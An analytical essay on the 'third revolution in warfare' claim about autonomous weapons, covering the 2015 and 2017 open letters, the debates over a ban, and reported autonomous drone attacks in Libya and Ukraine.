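# Autonomous Weapons as the "Third Revolution in Warfare"

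## The 2015 open letter from AI and robotics researchers

An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without human intervention. In July 2015, artificial intelligence (AI) and robotics researchers published an open letter calling for a ban on some of these weapons. They wrote that autonomous weapons "have been described as the third revolution in warfare", counting gunpowder and nuclear arms as the first two. A revolution in this sense changes how armies fight and who can win, rather than only improving existing methods. Founders of AI and robotics companies repeated the phrase in a 2017 letter to the United Nations.

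The Future of Life Institute's *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter* (2015) gives one example of an autonomous weapon, an armed quadcopter (a small aircraft with four rotors) that searches for people who fit a set description and kills them. The letter excludes remotely piloted weapons, such as most armed drones, because a person makes the targeting decisions from a distance. It also excludes cruise missiles, which steer themselves over long routes but have targets that people choose before launch.

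In *Banning Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2022), Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist and one of the letter's organisers, explains the difference using a chess program. People write the program and start it, but it then picks its own moves in positions nobody has seen before. An autonomous weapon likewise picks its target from what its camera detects after launch, so the person who sends it out cannot know exactly what it will hit.

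People still set the goals and switch the weapon on. Christof Heyns, a South African law professor, reported to the UN Human Rights Council as its independent expert on unlawful killings. Heyns (2013), in *Report of the Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions*, described a scale of human control. A human "in the loop" decides whether to fire, while a human "on the loop" watches and can override the machine. Heyns doubted that the override would be much use, since the machine may decide in nanoseconds on information its supervisor cannot see. He treated such a weapon as autonomous in practice.

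International humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, requires attackers to distinguish civilians from fighters and to avoid disproportionate civilian harm. In the debate over autonomous weapons, "meaningful human control" means that people understand and influence an attack enough to direct it and answer for it, though the term has no agreed legal definition. The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty with 128 parties, restricts particular weapons through separate binding agreements called protocols. Its members have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014.

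### Where the phrase comes from

The signatories wrote that autonomous weapons had been described as the third revolution in warfare, but they did not say who had described them that way. Russell had published nearly the same sentence two months earlier, in a May 2015 comment in the journal Nature, where he also attributed the phrase to others.

Heyns made a similar comparison in his April 2013 report. He wrote that the "robotics revolution" had been described as "the next major revolution in military affairs", equal to the arrival of gunpowder and nuclear bombs. His footnote cites page 203 of *Wired for War*, a 2009 book by the political scientist Peter Singer. It is unclear from the texts whether the letter's drafters took the comparison from either man.

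Heyns applied the comparison to military robots in general, including remotely piloted aircraft. Only afterwards did he single out autonomous weapons, arguing that they would change who uses a weapon as well as what it can do. In 2015 the signatories applied the whole comparison to autonomous weapons alone, which is a harder claim to establish. A war transformed by remotely piloted drones is evidence for Heyns's claim but does not by itself support theirs.

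Some press coverage made the claim even stronger. Huddleston (2015), in *Elon Musk joins the call for a ban on autonomous weapons*, wrote in Fortune that in the institute's view such weapons "represent" the third revolution, omitting the words "have been described as". The letter contains no argument for the phrase, which conveys how high the stakes are before the reasoning begins.

### The launch and the signatories

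Russell addressed a CCW meeting in Geneva as an AI expert in April 2015. He hoped to appeal to the self-interest of governments, but found afterwards that he was popular with the ambassadors of Cuba, Pakistan and Venezuela and not with the Americans and the British. AI researchers who supported a treaty concluded that presentations to diplomats would not be enough, and the letter followed in July.

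Russell and Toby Walsh, an AI professor at the University of New South Wales, announced the letter on 28 July in Buenos Aires at the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence (IJCAI), one of the field's main gatherings. The Future of Life Institute, a research and advocacy organisation concerned with large-scale risks from technology, helped to organise the letter, hosted the text and checked the signatures. Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist and one of the institute's founders, announced it on the institute's behalf in *Open letter on AI weapons* (Tegmark, 2015). The text was already public on 27 July, when Prupis (2015) reported on it for the news site Common Dreams.

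Newspapers focused on Elon Musk, Stephen Hawking and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, but the signatories from inside the field carry more weight as evidence. Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Artificial intelligence experts call for ban* (2015) lists Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, with 21 of his engineers and scientists, the Harvard computer scientist Barbara Grosz, and more than 14 current and past presidents of AI and robotics associations. The campaign is a coalition of non-governmental organisations that was already pressing for a treaty. *Ban Killer Robots before They Become Weapons of Mass Destruction*, which its members wrote for Scientific American, compares the letter with Albert Einstein and Bertrand Russell's appeal against nuclear weapons. That appeal came ten years after Hiroshima, whereas the AI researchers were trying to speak out before autonomous weapons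 were in use.

Reports of the letter give very different totals, because people went on signing for years.

| Date of count | AI and robotics researchers | Other signatories | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 July 2015 | more than 1,000 experts in all | | Prupis |
| 29 July 2015 | over 1,700 | over 11,000 | Tegmark |
| Early August 2015 | more than 17,000 in all | | Scientific American |
| 15 January 2016 | 3,037 | more than 17,000 | Campaign to Stop Killer Robots |
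| 2022 | 4,667 | nearly 27,000 | Issues in Science and Technology |
| May 2026 | 34,378 in all | | Future of Life Institute |

In counts that separate AI and robotics researchers from other signatories, the researchers make up about one signatory in seven. They were well placed to judge what engineers could build, but they had no special authority on what governments, arms dealers and terrorists would do, which is the subject of much of the letter.

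### The argument

The signatories reasoned in five steps:

1. Armies will be able to deploy autonomous weapons within years.
2. If one major military power pushes ahead, a global arms race is "virtually inevitable".
3. The weapons need no costly or rare raw materials, so every significant military power will be able to mass-produce them.
4. They will then reach the black market, and with it terrorists, dictators and warlords.
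5. Offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control should therefore be banned.

Everything before the recommendation is a forecast, apart from the remark about raw materials.

The forecast about feasibility had the best support. Russell had listed the components in Geneva. Quadcopters and other vehicles to carry the weapon were on sale. Software in self-driving cars could already track people and vehicles on video. Programs that played multiplayer video games could make tactical decisions, and piloted drones already carried suitable munitions. He argued that a weapon is also easier to build than a self-driving car, because a car must not make mistakes, while armies would accept a weapon that works 80 percent of the time. His robotics colleagues thought such weapons were at most 18 months away. Arms control groups, including Human Rights Watch, were then saying 20 to 30 years.

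In 2016 Michael Fallon, then Britain's defence secretary, replied to a letter from AI researchers who had asked his government to consider a ban. According to a later hearing in the UK Parliament, he said that fully autonomous systems did not exist and were unlikely to for many years, "if at all". Russell told the hearing that Britain was setting a much higher standard for the word "autonomous" than other countries did. The disagreement over when such weapons would arrive was therefore partly about how to define them.

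The letter also called the weapons feasible only in a limited sense, "practically if not legally", and Russell later granted that AI which recognises lawful targets better than people do was probably out of reach in 2015. A machine that finds and kills people is much easier to make than one that can tell a fighter from a civilian, so autonomous weapons would be ready for their worst uses before they could be used lawfully.

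The signatories gave no argument for their prediction of an arms race. Heyns had supplied part of one in 2013, when states able to build autonomous weapons were saying that they did not plan to use them. He pointed out that armies had at first meant to use aeroplanes, and later drones, only for surveillance. Once a technology offers an advantage over an enemy, he wrote, "initial intentions are often cast aside". This makes a race plausible but falls well short of showing that it is "virtually inevitable", as the signatories claimed. Their prediction is also hard to test, because they did not say how much development counts as pushing ahead or what separates a race from ordinary military modernisation. They also asked whether to "start" a race or prevent one, which assumes that none had begun.

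The letter's argument depends mainly on autonomous weapons being cheap. The signatories predicted that they would become "the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow", after the Soviet-designed rifle used by armies and insurgents all over the world. Inferring low cost from the raw materials is a little hasty, since sensors, engineering and testing cost money too. But a small armed drone needs nothing as hard to obtain as the enriched uranium or plutonium in a nuclear bomb, and its software costs almost nothing to copy once written.

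Russell's version of this prediction is more drastic. He describes a quadcopter smaller than a tin of shoe polish, carrying three grams of explosive, enough to kill a person at close range. A shipping container could hold a million of them. Since none needs a pilot, one person could launch them all, and Russell concludes that they would be weapons of mass destruction. He calls the scenario speculative, but it explains why he thinks autonomy matters more than remote control. A million piloted drones would need about a million pilots, so the shortage of people limits how much killing one commander can order.

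The letter's comparisons of autonomous weapons to Kalashnikovs and to nuclear arms don't fit well together. Nuclear weapons changed the balance of power partly because few states could get them, while the rifle mattered because it was available to nearly anyone. If the letter's forecast of cheap, widespread weapons is right, the revolution would come more from what small states and armed groups could do to others than from one great power's advantage over another.

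### What the ban would cover

The signatories did not define "offensive". The Conversation's *AI researchers should not retreat from battlefield robots* noted within days of the launch that the word apparently allowed defensive autonomous weapons. The signatories therefore asked for less than the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, which wanted a comprehensive ban on fully autonomous weapons. An obvious reason for the exemption is that missile defence systems have to fire faster than a person can react. Russell instead leaves such systems out because they shoot at missiles and not at people. An inspector could apply that distinction between targets, but "offensive" describes a purpose, and the same battery can protect a city or an advancing column.

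"Beyond meaningful human control" raises a similar difficulty. The campaign group Article 36 had coined "meaningful human control" in 2013, and Popular Science's *A Ban on Autonomous Killer Robots Is Inevitable* pointed out in its coverage of the letter that the term had no settled meaning. If an autonomous weapon acts without human intervention by definition, the qualifier either adds nothing or implies that some autonomous weapons remain under control, perhaps because a commander has limited where and for how long they search for targets. The signatories did not choose between these readings. George Dvorsky, a journalist who signed, read the phrase differently in Gizmodo's *Why the Argument Against a Ban on Autonomous Killer Robots Falls Flat*. He applied it to future systems, far more advanced than an armed quadcopter, that would have greater than human intelligence and fight each other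 too fast for people to follow. The Cipher Brief's *Killer robots drive concern* later observed that both qualifiers gave the letter flexibility but created new problems of definition.

The signatories cited earlier treaties to show that a ban could work. Chemists and biologists had supported the treaties against chemical and biological weapons, and physicists had supported those against nuclear weapons in space and blinding lasers. These examples support the point about professional conscience reasonably well, but signatures do not prove that "most" AI researchers wanted nothing to do with weapons, and nobody had surveyed them. The claim that the treaties have "successfully" prohibited chemical weapons also needs qualifying, because a nerve gas attack had killed hundreds of people at Ghouta in Syria two years earlier.

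Biological weapons are the closest precedent. In 1966 American biologists and chemists warned President Lyndon Johnson that biological weapons, once perfected, would become a cheap and widespread means of mass killing. His successor, Richard Nixon, came to believe that they would make the United States less safe and renounced them in 1969, and Britain helped to start the talks that produced the Biological Weapons Convention. Russell makes the same appeal to self-interest about autonomous weapons. But while Nixon had decided that biological weapons were a liability, Russell suspected that the American and British officials he met in 2015 saw autonomy as a way to keep ahead of their enemies. Scientists' disapproval does not change that calculation. States would also find it harder to distinguish banned weapons from permitted ones, because a biological weapon must contain a biological agent,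 whereas an autonomous drone may differ from a piloted one only in its software.

### The exchange in IEEE Spectrum

In the week of the launch, Evan Ackerman, an editor at the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum, published a reply titled *We Should Not Ban "Killer Robots"*. He mainly argued that a ban could not stop the technology. Vice's *Or Maybe We Shouldn't Ban Killer Robots* quotes him at length, saying that companies will keep giving quadcopters more range, payload and autonomy because "everybody wants delivery drones", and that armies want the same qualities. He thought it more sensible to make armed robots ethical. Robots might come to identify enemies as well as soldiers do, he thought, by working through the rules of engagement, such as whether the target is armed, whether the weapon is pointing at you and whether it has been fired.

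Ackerman also objected to blaming technology for human choices. The signatories had mentioned the worry that robots make it easier to go to war, and he answered that technology had done so ever since people first threw rocks instead of punches.

His list of questions leaves out a lot. Human Rights Watch had already raised the case of a child with a toy gun, for whom the answer to both questions about the weapon in hand might well be yes. The list also has no question about whether a fighter is surrendering or too badly wounded to fight.

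Russell, Tegmark and Walsh replied to Ackerman in the same magazine, in *Why We Really Should Ban Autonomous Weapons*. They argued that his case against a ban would also apply to every other weapons treaty, including those that have worked, and that stigma has limited the use of banned weapons even where states have broken a ban or not joined it. They questioned the proposal to build ethical robots, asking how anyone would enforce ethics in an enemy's machines if stopping the enemy from building them was already too hard. They also said Ackerman was inconsistent in assuming both that trained soldiers break the laws of war often enough for robots to improve on them and that dictators and terrorists would not set their robots to break those laws.

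This reply answers the general claim that bans are futile. It is less complete as an answer about autonomous weapons, because drones have a large commercial market and blinding lasers have nothing comparable. The reply to the argument for ethical robots is stronger, since ethical software in one army's weapons does not restrain the people who most worried the signatories.

The roboticist Ronald Arkin made the humanitarian case more carefully in IEEE Spectrum's *Warfighting Robots Could Reduce Civilian Casualties*, which drew on a text he wrote in 2013. His university dates the article to 5 August (Georgia Tech, 2015), and it links to the reply by Russell, Tegmark and Walsh, so they were answering Ackerman, not Arkin. Arkin argued that soldiers commit war crimes because of revenge, fear, frustration, poor training or unclear orders. A robot, he said, has no anger, and because it does not need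 to protect itself, it can hold its fire when a target is uncertain. It can also combine information from many sensors faster than a person, and it could report violations by the troops beside it. He thought there might be a moral duty to use such machines if they came to follow international humanitarian law better than soldiers do.

Arkin hedged all this. He listed recognizing civilians and fighters who are out of action among the "profound technological challenges", and he did not expect ethical robots soon. He did not oppose a ban in principle, but he thought a moratorium was a better demand, which Heyns had also recommended to states in 2013.

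Arkin's argument is the most serious objection to the letter, and the reply to Ackerman covers only part of it. A disciplined army might kill fewer civilians with his robots than with frightened nineteen-year-old soldiers, and nothing in the letter shows otherwise. Russell answered more fully in 2022, writing that the argument assumes armies will use autonomous weapons much as they use drones now. Total civilian deaths are the average number per attack multiplied by the number of attacks. If robots halved the civilian deaths per attack but were cheap enough that armies and militias made three times as many attacks, total civilian deaths would rise by half. Arkin was writing about the harm per attack, while the signatories were writing mostly about how many attacks there would be and who would make them. Accuracy doesn't protect civilians from an attacker who wants to kill them, since a weapon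 that identifies people well would help a militia kill members of one ethnic group.

Vice's writer noticed another weakness in the humanitarian case. Software that can tell civilians from combatants could advise a soldier, who would still make the decision. Some of Arkin's benefits do require replacing the soldier with a machine, above all that a machine can be allowed to be destroyed rather than fire too early. But a remotely piloted weapon already offers much of that benefit, since its operator is in no danger.

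### Cheap weapons and a verifiable ban

Ackerman and the signatories agreed that almost anyone will be able to build these weapons. The signatories wanted a ban for that reason, but Ackerman thought a ban would fail because of it. In *Why we should welcome 'killer robots', not ban them*, Jai Galliott (2015), a robotics researcher who had once supported the campaign, also argued that UN bans were useless. Walsh took up this objection in The Conversation's *We should not dismiss the dangers of killer robots so quickly*.

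A ban on autonomous weapons would be difficult to verify. Inspectors can account for uranium and plutonium because both are scarce and few plants make them. Motors, cameras and processors are common, and an inspector who clears a piloted drone cannot be sure that nobody will later load software that makes it autonomous. The signatories argued that the weapons would spread widely because they need no rare materials, but this also means inspectors lack the easiest thing to check.

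Biological weapons are an inconclusive precedent. They were also cheap, and states still banned them, but the convention had no inspectors and the Soviet Union secretly kept making them for years. This history shows that a weapon's cheapness can persuade governments to sign a ban, but not that they can detect violations.

The letter suggests a partial answer, since it forecasts that the weapons will reach terrorists after armies have begun to mass-produce them. A group that assembles a dozen armed drones in a workshop is dangerous, but much less so than one with Russell's container of a million. Making that many takes factories, suppliers and staff, which are harder to hide than a workshop. A treaty that kept states and large firms from making the weapons would cut off much of the supply, even if it didn't stop small workshops.

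Russell has since helped look for a rule that is easier to check. In late 2019 Tegmark brought supporters and opponents of autonomous weapons together at his house in Boston, and the group considered banning only the small ones by setting a minimum weight and explosive payload. Inspectors could check a drone's weight without reading its code. The model was the St Petersburg Declaration of 1868, which outlawed exploding projectiles under 400 grams. Russell thought such a rule was better than nothing but far from ideal, because it would accept in practice that machines may decide whom to kill, and because he expected a black market in the small weapons to appear anyway.

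## The 2017 founders' letter to the United Nations

In August 2017 Toby Walsh released another open letter, this time to the CCW from founders of AI and robotics companies. He released it in Melbourne at the opening of IJCAI, the conference where he and Russell had launched the 2015 letter. The CCW's new Group of Governmental Experts on autonomous weapons was due to begin its first meeting that day, 21 August, but the meeting did not take place because a few states had not paid their contributions to the UN. In IEEE Spectrum's *Industry Urges United Nations to Ban Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, Walsh complained that the talks had stalled "for the want of a few hundred thousand dollars".

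His university counted 116 founders from 26 countries in its press release, Future of Life Institute's *Killer robots* (2017). The page that hosts the letter, Future of Life Institute's *An Open Letter to the United Nations Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons* (2017), now shows 110 signatures, and the reason for the difference is unclear. Elon Musk signed, as did Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman of Google's DeepMind. Russell also signed, along with Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Jürgen Schmidhuber, three pioneers of deep learning, the method behind most current AI. The list also includes founders from China and Russia.

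Walsh wanted to show that industry shared the researchers' concerns. Until then only one company, Canada's Clearpath Robotics, had formally called for a ban, and its co-founder Ryan Gariepy was the first to sign the letter. The founders wrote "as companies", but their signatures did not commit their firms, let alone parent companies such as Google. The big arms manufacturers did not sign. *Elon Musk and AI Experts Call for Total Ban on Robotic Weapons* (Morris, 2017) named Raytheon and BAE Systems among the firms already selling or developing autonomous weapons or the technology for them.

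### How the wording changed

In 2015 the signatories wrote that autonomous weapons "have been described as" the third revolution in warfare. The founders wrote that these weapons "threaten to become" the third revolution, so they were making the claim themselves, but about the future. They left out gunpowder and nuclear arms, so a newcomer would not learn what the first two revolutions were. The new wording is easier to defend but harder to test, since the founders gave no date and did not say what would count as a revolution.

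The researchers had asked for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control. The founders instead asked states to prevent an arms race in these weapons, protect civilians from their misuse and avoid their destabilising effects, and ended by imploring states to "find a way to protect us all from these dangers". The word "ban" appears in the press release but not in the letter, which Morris called "more circumspect".

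Walsh told IEEE Spectrum that he wanted a ban like those on chemical weapons and blinding lasers. Gariepy also supported a ban, but said he had not found any technical feature that both makes a weapon fully autonomous and is easy for an outsider to audit. He suggested auditable fail-safes, which would not stop a weapon from firing on its own but would help hold the person who authorised the attack accountable. Because founders with either view could sign the letter, their signatures are good evidence that they wanted governments to act, but weaker evidence that they all wanted a ban.

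### Scale

The founders predicted that autonomous weapons would allow war "at a scale greater than ever", but did not explain why. Russell's argument about pilots provides the reason. To use invented figures, suppose a commander wants 10,000 small drones in the air at once. Remotely piloted drones would require about 10,000 pilots, but if the drones are autonomous and one technician can prepare 200 of them for launch, 50 technicians are enough. Doubling the attack would then take another 50 technicians instead of another 10,000 pilots.

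Russell calls them weapons of mass destruction for this reason. He adds in *Issues in Science and Technology* that, unlike nuclear weapons, they are scalable. A conflict could grow from ten deaths to a thousand to a hundred thousand without anyone crossing an obvious line, such as the first use of a nuclear bomb, at which other governments might step in.

Autonomous weapons don't need pilots, but they still need factories, transport, batteries and explosives. Given enough time, 100 pilots could make 10,000 attacks by flying one drone after another. Autonomy therefore matters most when the attacks have to happen all at once, before people can take cover. The crew of one bomber can already kill on a large scale, but doing so cheaply while choosing the victims by description would be new.

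The argument is also stronger for massacres than for battles. Choussat (2026), a researcher at the Center for AI Safety, points out that a drone on a battlefield has to tell camouflaged enemies from friendly troops and avoid decoys, which is why people still pilot most small attack drones. A drone sent to kill civilians indiscriminately doesn't have to do any of this, so an army might be able to commit mass murder with autonomous weapons before it could rely on them to win a war.

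### Speed

The founders also warned of war "at timescales faster than humans can comprehend". For example, two hostile navies might each post autonomous drone boats along a disputed sea border, with orders to return fire. A faulty sensor on one boat reads an enemy boat's turn as an attack, and the boat shoots. The enemy boats detect the shot and fire back. The first navy's software responds to this real attack by sending more boats, and the other side's software does the same. Within a minute or so, the two governments are in a battle that neither ordered, even though every machine has followed its instructions.

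Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who led the working group behind the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, calls this a "flash war". He takes the name from the stock market's flash crash of 6 May 2010, when trading programs reacting to one another helped drive American share prices sharply down. Prices recovered most of the loss within the hour. Scharre told Michigan Public (2018) that in a flash war robots would start shooting each other while people were "scrambling to put a lid back on it". He later told 80,000 Hours that competition pushes each side to go faster to keep up.

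The comparison with the stock market understates the danger in one respect. An exchange can halt trading and cancel the worst trades afterwards, as American exchanges did in 2010, but nobody has that authority over two warring armies, and deaths cannot be undone. Armies can slow the fighting by limiting how many shots a machine may fire on its own, or by requiring an officer's approval for anything beyond immediate self-defence. But a navy may lose boats while they wait for approval if the enemy's boats can fire without it.

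This makes accidental escalation a serious risk wherever both sides automate retaliation. The risk is smaller for weapons that only search a limited area for a limited time. Fast battles would not necessarily lead to short wars. Scharre expects that people will still have to suffer and die before governments agree to stop fighting, and Russell similarly thinks wars end when the death and destruction become untenable.

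### Terror and hacking

The founders wrote that "despots and terrorists" would use autonomous weapons against innocent people. The reasoning about terrorists is the same as in 2015, that cheap weapons spread. Autonomous weapons would also appeal to despots because soldiers ordered to fire on a crowd sometimes refuse or change sides. A despot could use the weapons instead, although he would still need loyal technicians.

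The founders' other new worry was about weapons "hacked to behave in undesirable ways". An intruder who takes over the link to a piloted drone controls only that drone, but one who alters the software shared by an autonomous fleet may control the whole fleet. Russell mentions that the weapons might turn on their owners once a war had started. But Choussat notes that a drone which makes its decisions on board has no pilot's signal for an enemy to jam or fake, so hacking would probably be rarer in flight and far worse when it succeeded. Russell says military planners already take the risk seriously, and it is more a reason for armies to be careful than an argument for a treaty.

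### The dispute over "Slaughterbots"

In November 2017, when the expert group finally met, Russell showed the delegates *Slaughterbots*, a short film funded by the Future of Life Institute. In the film, an arms company's chief executive demonstrates a palm-sized drone that finds a person by facial recognition and fires a small explosive charge into their skull. Unknown attackers then use such drones to kill members of the US Congress and student activists. Russell wanted to replace the popular image of the Terminator, a conscious robot that hates people, with something engineers could build.

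Many of his AI colleagues thought the sales pitch was real. The Russian ambassador angrily asked why the meeting was discussing science fiction, and said such weapons could not exist for another 25 or 30 years. According to *Drone Swarms*, a US government publication, the film had more than 70 million views by the end of 2018.

Scharre replied in IEEE Spectrum in December. His employer, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, carries the opening in CNAS's *Why You Shouldn't Fear 'Slaughterbots'* (2017), where he calls the film good propaganda and a miserable argument for a ban. He accepted that the technology existed. What he disputed were four assumptions, which Mind Matters' *Slaughterbots* (2018) quotes in full:

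- governments will mass-produce tiny lethal drones as weapons of mass destruction;
- no effective defence exists;
- governments cannot keep military-grade weapons away from terrorists;
- terrorists can carry out large coordinated attacks.

Russell, Anthony Aguirre, Ariel Conn and Max Tegmark replied to Scharre in the same magazine in January 2018. They still found it plausible that autonomous weapons could become scalable weapons of mass destruction. They thought his doubts about a ban were inconsistent with the history of arms treaties, and they called it wishful thinking to expect an unregulated arms race to make people safer.

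Scharre's objection about mass production is partly mistaken, because a government can end up with a weapon of mass destruction without wanting one. If an army buys a million small drones to use against enemy soldiers, it or a later government could use them against a city. Russell claimed that the weapons become weapons of mass destruction "automatically because you can launch as many as you want". This still requires some army to want that many small anti-personnel drones, and neither side could show in 2018 whether any army did.

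Scharre was right that the film's "unstoppable" drones are fiction. He listed ways to shoot down, jam or trap small drones, and said that chicken wire would defeat the ones in the film. But chicken wire on a building doesn't protect people in the street outside. Choussat argues that present defences can cover particular places but would struggle to cover a whole city, and that governments have to install them before an attack. Because the drones are cheap, an attacker can also make up for losses by sending more. If a defence stops three drones out of four, an attacker needs four times as many for the same number of hits, which raises the cost of the attack without preventing it. Only a defence that disables nearly all the drones at once would remove the attacker's advantage in numbers.

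Scharre's doubts about terrorists have held up best. A group that steals or buys a few military drones is still far from able to launch thousands together. In his last contribution, CNAS's *Debating Slaughterbots and the Future of Autonomous Weapons* (2018), he observed that people who agree on what is technically feasible can still disagree about how politics and institutions will respond. Armed groups had just sent 13 homemade drones against a Russian air base in Syria and three remote-controlled boats against a Saudi-flagged oil tanker. Scharre expected more such attacks, larger and more autonomous, but not on the scale of mass destruction.

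Some years later, experts told The Cipher Brief they were baffled that terrorists had not yet attacked civilians with armed drones outside a war zone. The absence of such attacks is evidence for Scharre's view, but it does not prove that terrorists will never carry them out. It also does not address the smaller attacks in the film. Murdering a roomful of politicians would take far fewer drones than destroying a city and would still be frightening.

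Scharre said a treaty banning autonomous weapons would not stop terrorists from making crude ones out of hobby drones. That is true, but a treaty could still keep armies from building the large stocks that most worried Russell. Scharre's other objection, that a ban might not cover the drones in the film at all because they are "fairly discriminate", is harder to answer. When someone loads a photograph of one named person, a human has arguably chosen the target and the drone only has to find it, much as a cruise missile does. The drone chooses the individuals itself if it is given a description, such as men of military age. The film shows drones doing both, so a treaty's drafters would need to specify whether it forbids both.

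### What the signers did next

The founders made no promises about their own companies in 2017. Some did a year later, when Musk, Russell and the three founders of DeepMind signed a pledge organised by the Future of Life Institute. They promised not to develop, make, sell or use autonomous weapons, and not to support anyone who did, according to Tangermann in Futurism. More than 160 organisations and 2,460 individuals signed, according to the Washington Post report in Slashdot's *Killer Robots Would Be 'Dangerously Destabilizing' Force in the World*.

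In 2018 Google published its own AI principles, which included a promise not to develop AI for weapons. It dropped that promise in February 2025, and Hassabis co-wrote the blog post that presented the revised principles. In July 2025 the Pentagon chose Google, Musk's company xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic to develop AI for national security work (Albon, 2025, *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI*). Such work can have little to do with weapons, so the award alone does not show that anyone broke the pledge.

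A Pentagon contest in early 2026 came much closer, offering $100 million for technology that lets a commander direct swarms of autonomous drones by voice. Bloomberg's *SpaceX to Compete in Pentagon Contest for Autonomous Drone Tech* (2026) cites people familiar with the matter as saying that Musk's SpaceX and its subsidiary xAI entered. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, the contest starts with software, and later phases include finding targets and eventually attacking them.

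Whether Musk has broken his 2018 pledge depends on who chooses the swarm's targets. If an officer names each target aloud, people still aim the weapons, and the swarm is a new way to control them. If the officer names an area and the drones pick what to hit, his companies are competing to help build what he promised not to support. The public descriptions of the contest do not make clear which is planned, and entering it does not show that either company has built a weapon. In either case, Musk has moved a long way from his earlier opposition to "new tools for killing people". If anything, his change of mind fits the 2017 prediction of an arms race.

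Other companies set different limits. OpenAI, which Musk co-founded, joined two competing defence firms, but only to turn spoken commands into digital instructions, not to operate the drones or choose targets, according to sources in Bloomberg's *OpenAI Tapped for Voice Control Tech in US Drone Swarm Trial* (2026). Google submitted a successful proposal, then told the government on 11 February that it was withdrawing. Bloomberg's *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest After Advancing* (2026) traces the decision to an internal ethics review. Google had turned down autonomous weapons work a year after dropping its written promise to refuse it, but its next review could approve such work.

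Musk has since gained a say in Pentagon planning. On 30 September 2026 Pete Hegseth, who runs the Pentagon, announced Project Meridian, a study of future warfare whose subjects include autonomy and robotics. Stanciuc (2026), in *Project Meridian*, reported that Musk, the arms entrepreneur Palmer Luckey and the former politician Newt Gingrich have 120 days to carry it out. Turse (2026), in *Pete Hegseth's Military of the Future*, objected that the project lets military contractors plan the forces that will buy their products.

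## What recent wars show about the letters' predictions

Drones carry out most of the strikes in the war between Russia and Ukraine. *Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes* (Thomas, 2026) reports that Mykhailo Fedorov, a former Ukrainian defence minister, put their share of battlefield strikes above 95 percent in September 2026. His figure counts drones of every kind, and people still choose the targets for nearly all of them. The war therefore tests the signatories' predictions about cheap weapons much better than their predictions about autonomous ones.

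### Who chooses the target in Ukraine

The pilot of a typical small attack drone watches its video through goggles, looks for a soldier or vehicle and steers into it. Jamming often breaks the link between pilot and drone. Both armies have responded with terminal guidance, in which the pilot marks a target on the screen and software steers the drone over the last stretch, even if the signal drops. Both also fly drones that trail a fibre-optic cable, which can't be jammed and lets the pilot steer until impact. With either method a person picks the target, whereas an autonomous weapon selects its own. The long-range drones that Russia sends to fixed coordinates are more like the cruise missiles that the 2015 signatories excluded from their definition of autonomous weapons.

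Neither army publishes separate figures for piloted drones, terminal guidance, and weapons that select their own targets. As of August 2026, both had used machine vision on a large scale only for terminal guidance, according to Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of a New York Times investigation. Piloted drones account for most of the fighting, and nobody has reliably measured terminal guidance's share. Weapons that select their own targets have been used in some tests and a few reported attacks.

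There is good evidence that drones dominate, though Fedorov had reason to overstate their role, since he was also calling for an "Army of Robots". Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds of RUSI, a London defence institute, estimated in February 2025 that drones accounted for 60 to 70 percent of Russia's damaged and destroyed equipment.

The evidence about who makes the decisions is weaker. A Ukrainian soldier quoted by Martyshchenko, in *«Знайшов – уразив. Уже без оператора»*, was delighted that the software spots targets a kilometre away that the pilot may not see. A pilot who accepts a box the software has drawn around something he cannot make out has only formally chosen the target. Marina Miron, a researcher at King's College London, says that commanders under pressure often do what the software suggests, and that outsiders cannot find out how much control people really keep. Her comments to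 Al Jazeera appear in Dominican Republic Post's *‘Attacks will be fully autonomous’* (2026).

### Reported attacks by autonomous weapons

In March 2021 a UN Panel of Experts described fighting in Libya the year before, when forces allied to the government in Tripoli drove back the army of Khalifa Haftar. The panel wrote that drones and autonomous weapons "such as the STM Kargu-2", a small Turkish quadcopter with an explosive charge, had hunted down Haftar's retreating convoys. It said the weapons could attack without a data link to their operator, and called this a "fire, forget and find" capability.

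The panel established that the Kargu-2 was in Libya. It did not show that any Kargu-2 had chosen its own target there or report that one had killed anybody, so the evidence did not support headlines about the first killing by an autonomous drone. The manufacturer said an operator has to approve each attack.

A claim about Ukraine is more direct but no better documented. Oleksandr Kokhanovskyi, who runs the Ukrainian drone maker Aero Center, described a single test in which quadcopters flew to the front line and switched to a "Terminator" mode, attacking any target they detected in a set area. InternetUA's *Україна провела випробування, під час якого повністю автономні дрони знищили російських військових* (2026) reports that piloted drones later found a couple of dead Russian soldiers. In Lrytas' *Lūžio taškas karyboje* (2026), he says his side never put the method into wider use. Syzov's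 *Вперше росіян на полі бою знищів український ШІ безпілотник* (2026) places the test near Bakhmut about two years earlier, during a Ukrainian counteroffensive, but that counteroffensive took place in 2023. Kokhanovskyi has a commercial interest in the claim, and bodies found afterwards on a busy front do not show which weapon killed them.

The best evidence comes from Zaporizhzhia, where a small winged Russian drone exploded near a petrol station on 6 July 2026, killing a student and two men. It was one of about six, none of which was transmitting radio signals. Ukrainian investigators who examined the wreckage of this drone and others found cameras and Nvidia minicomputers, but no antennas for an operator's commands. The computers' unencrypted memory held pictures of the terrain and code for recognising particular kinds of target. The investigators concluded that an operator had sent the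 drone to the petrol station and that its software then picked what to hit, probably a propane tank. The drone failed to get round a building and exploded short of its target, according to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026).

A drone without an antenna cannot take orders after launch, so nobody was steering this one at the end. Whether it chose its target depends on its code, which the public knows about only from Ukrainian officials and experts. New York Times reporters photographed the minicomputers in two other drones, but the newspaper did not show the wreckage of the one that killed three civilians. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, called the attack the first documented case of a Russian autonomous system causing civilian deaths. Tu.no's *Russland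 tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina* (2026) also reports her more cautious remark that the chips are the best evidence that Russia is experimenting with AI.

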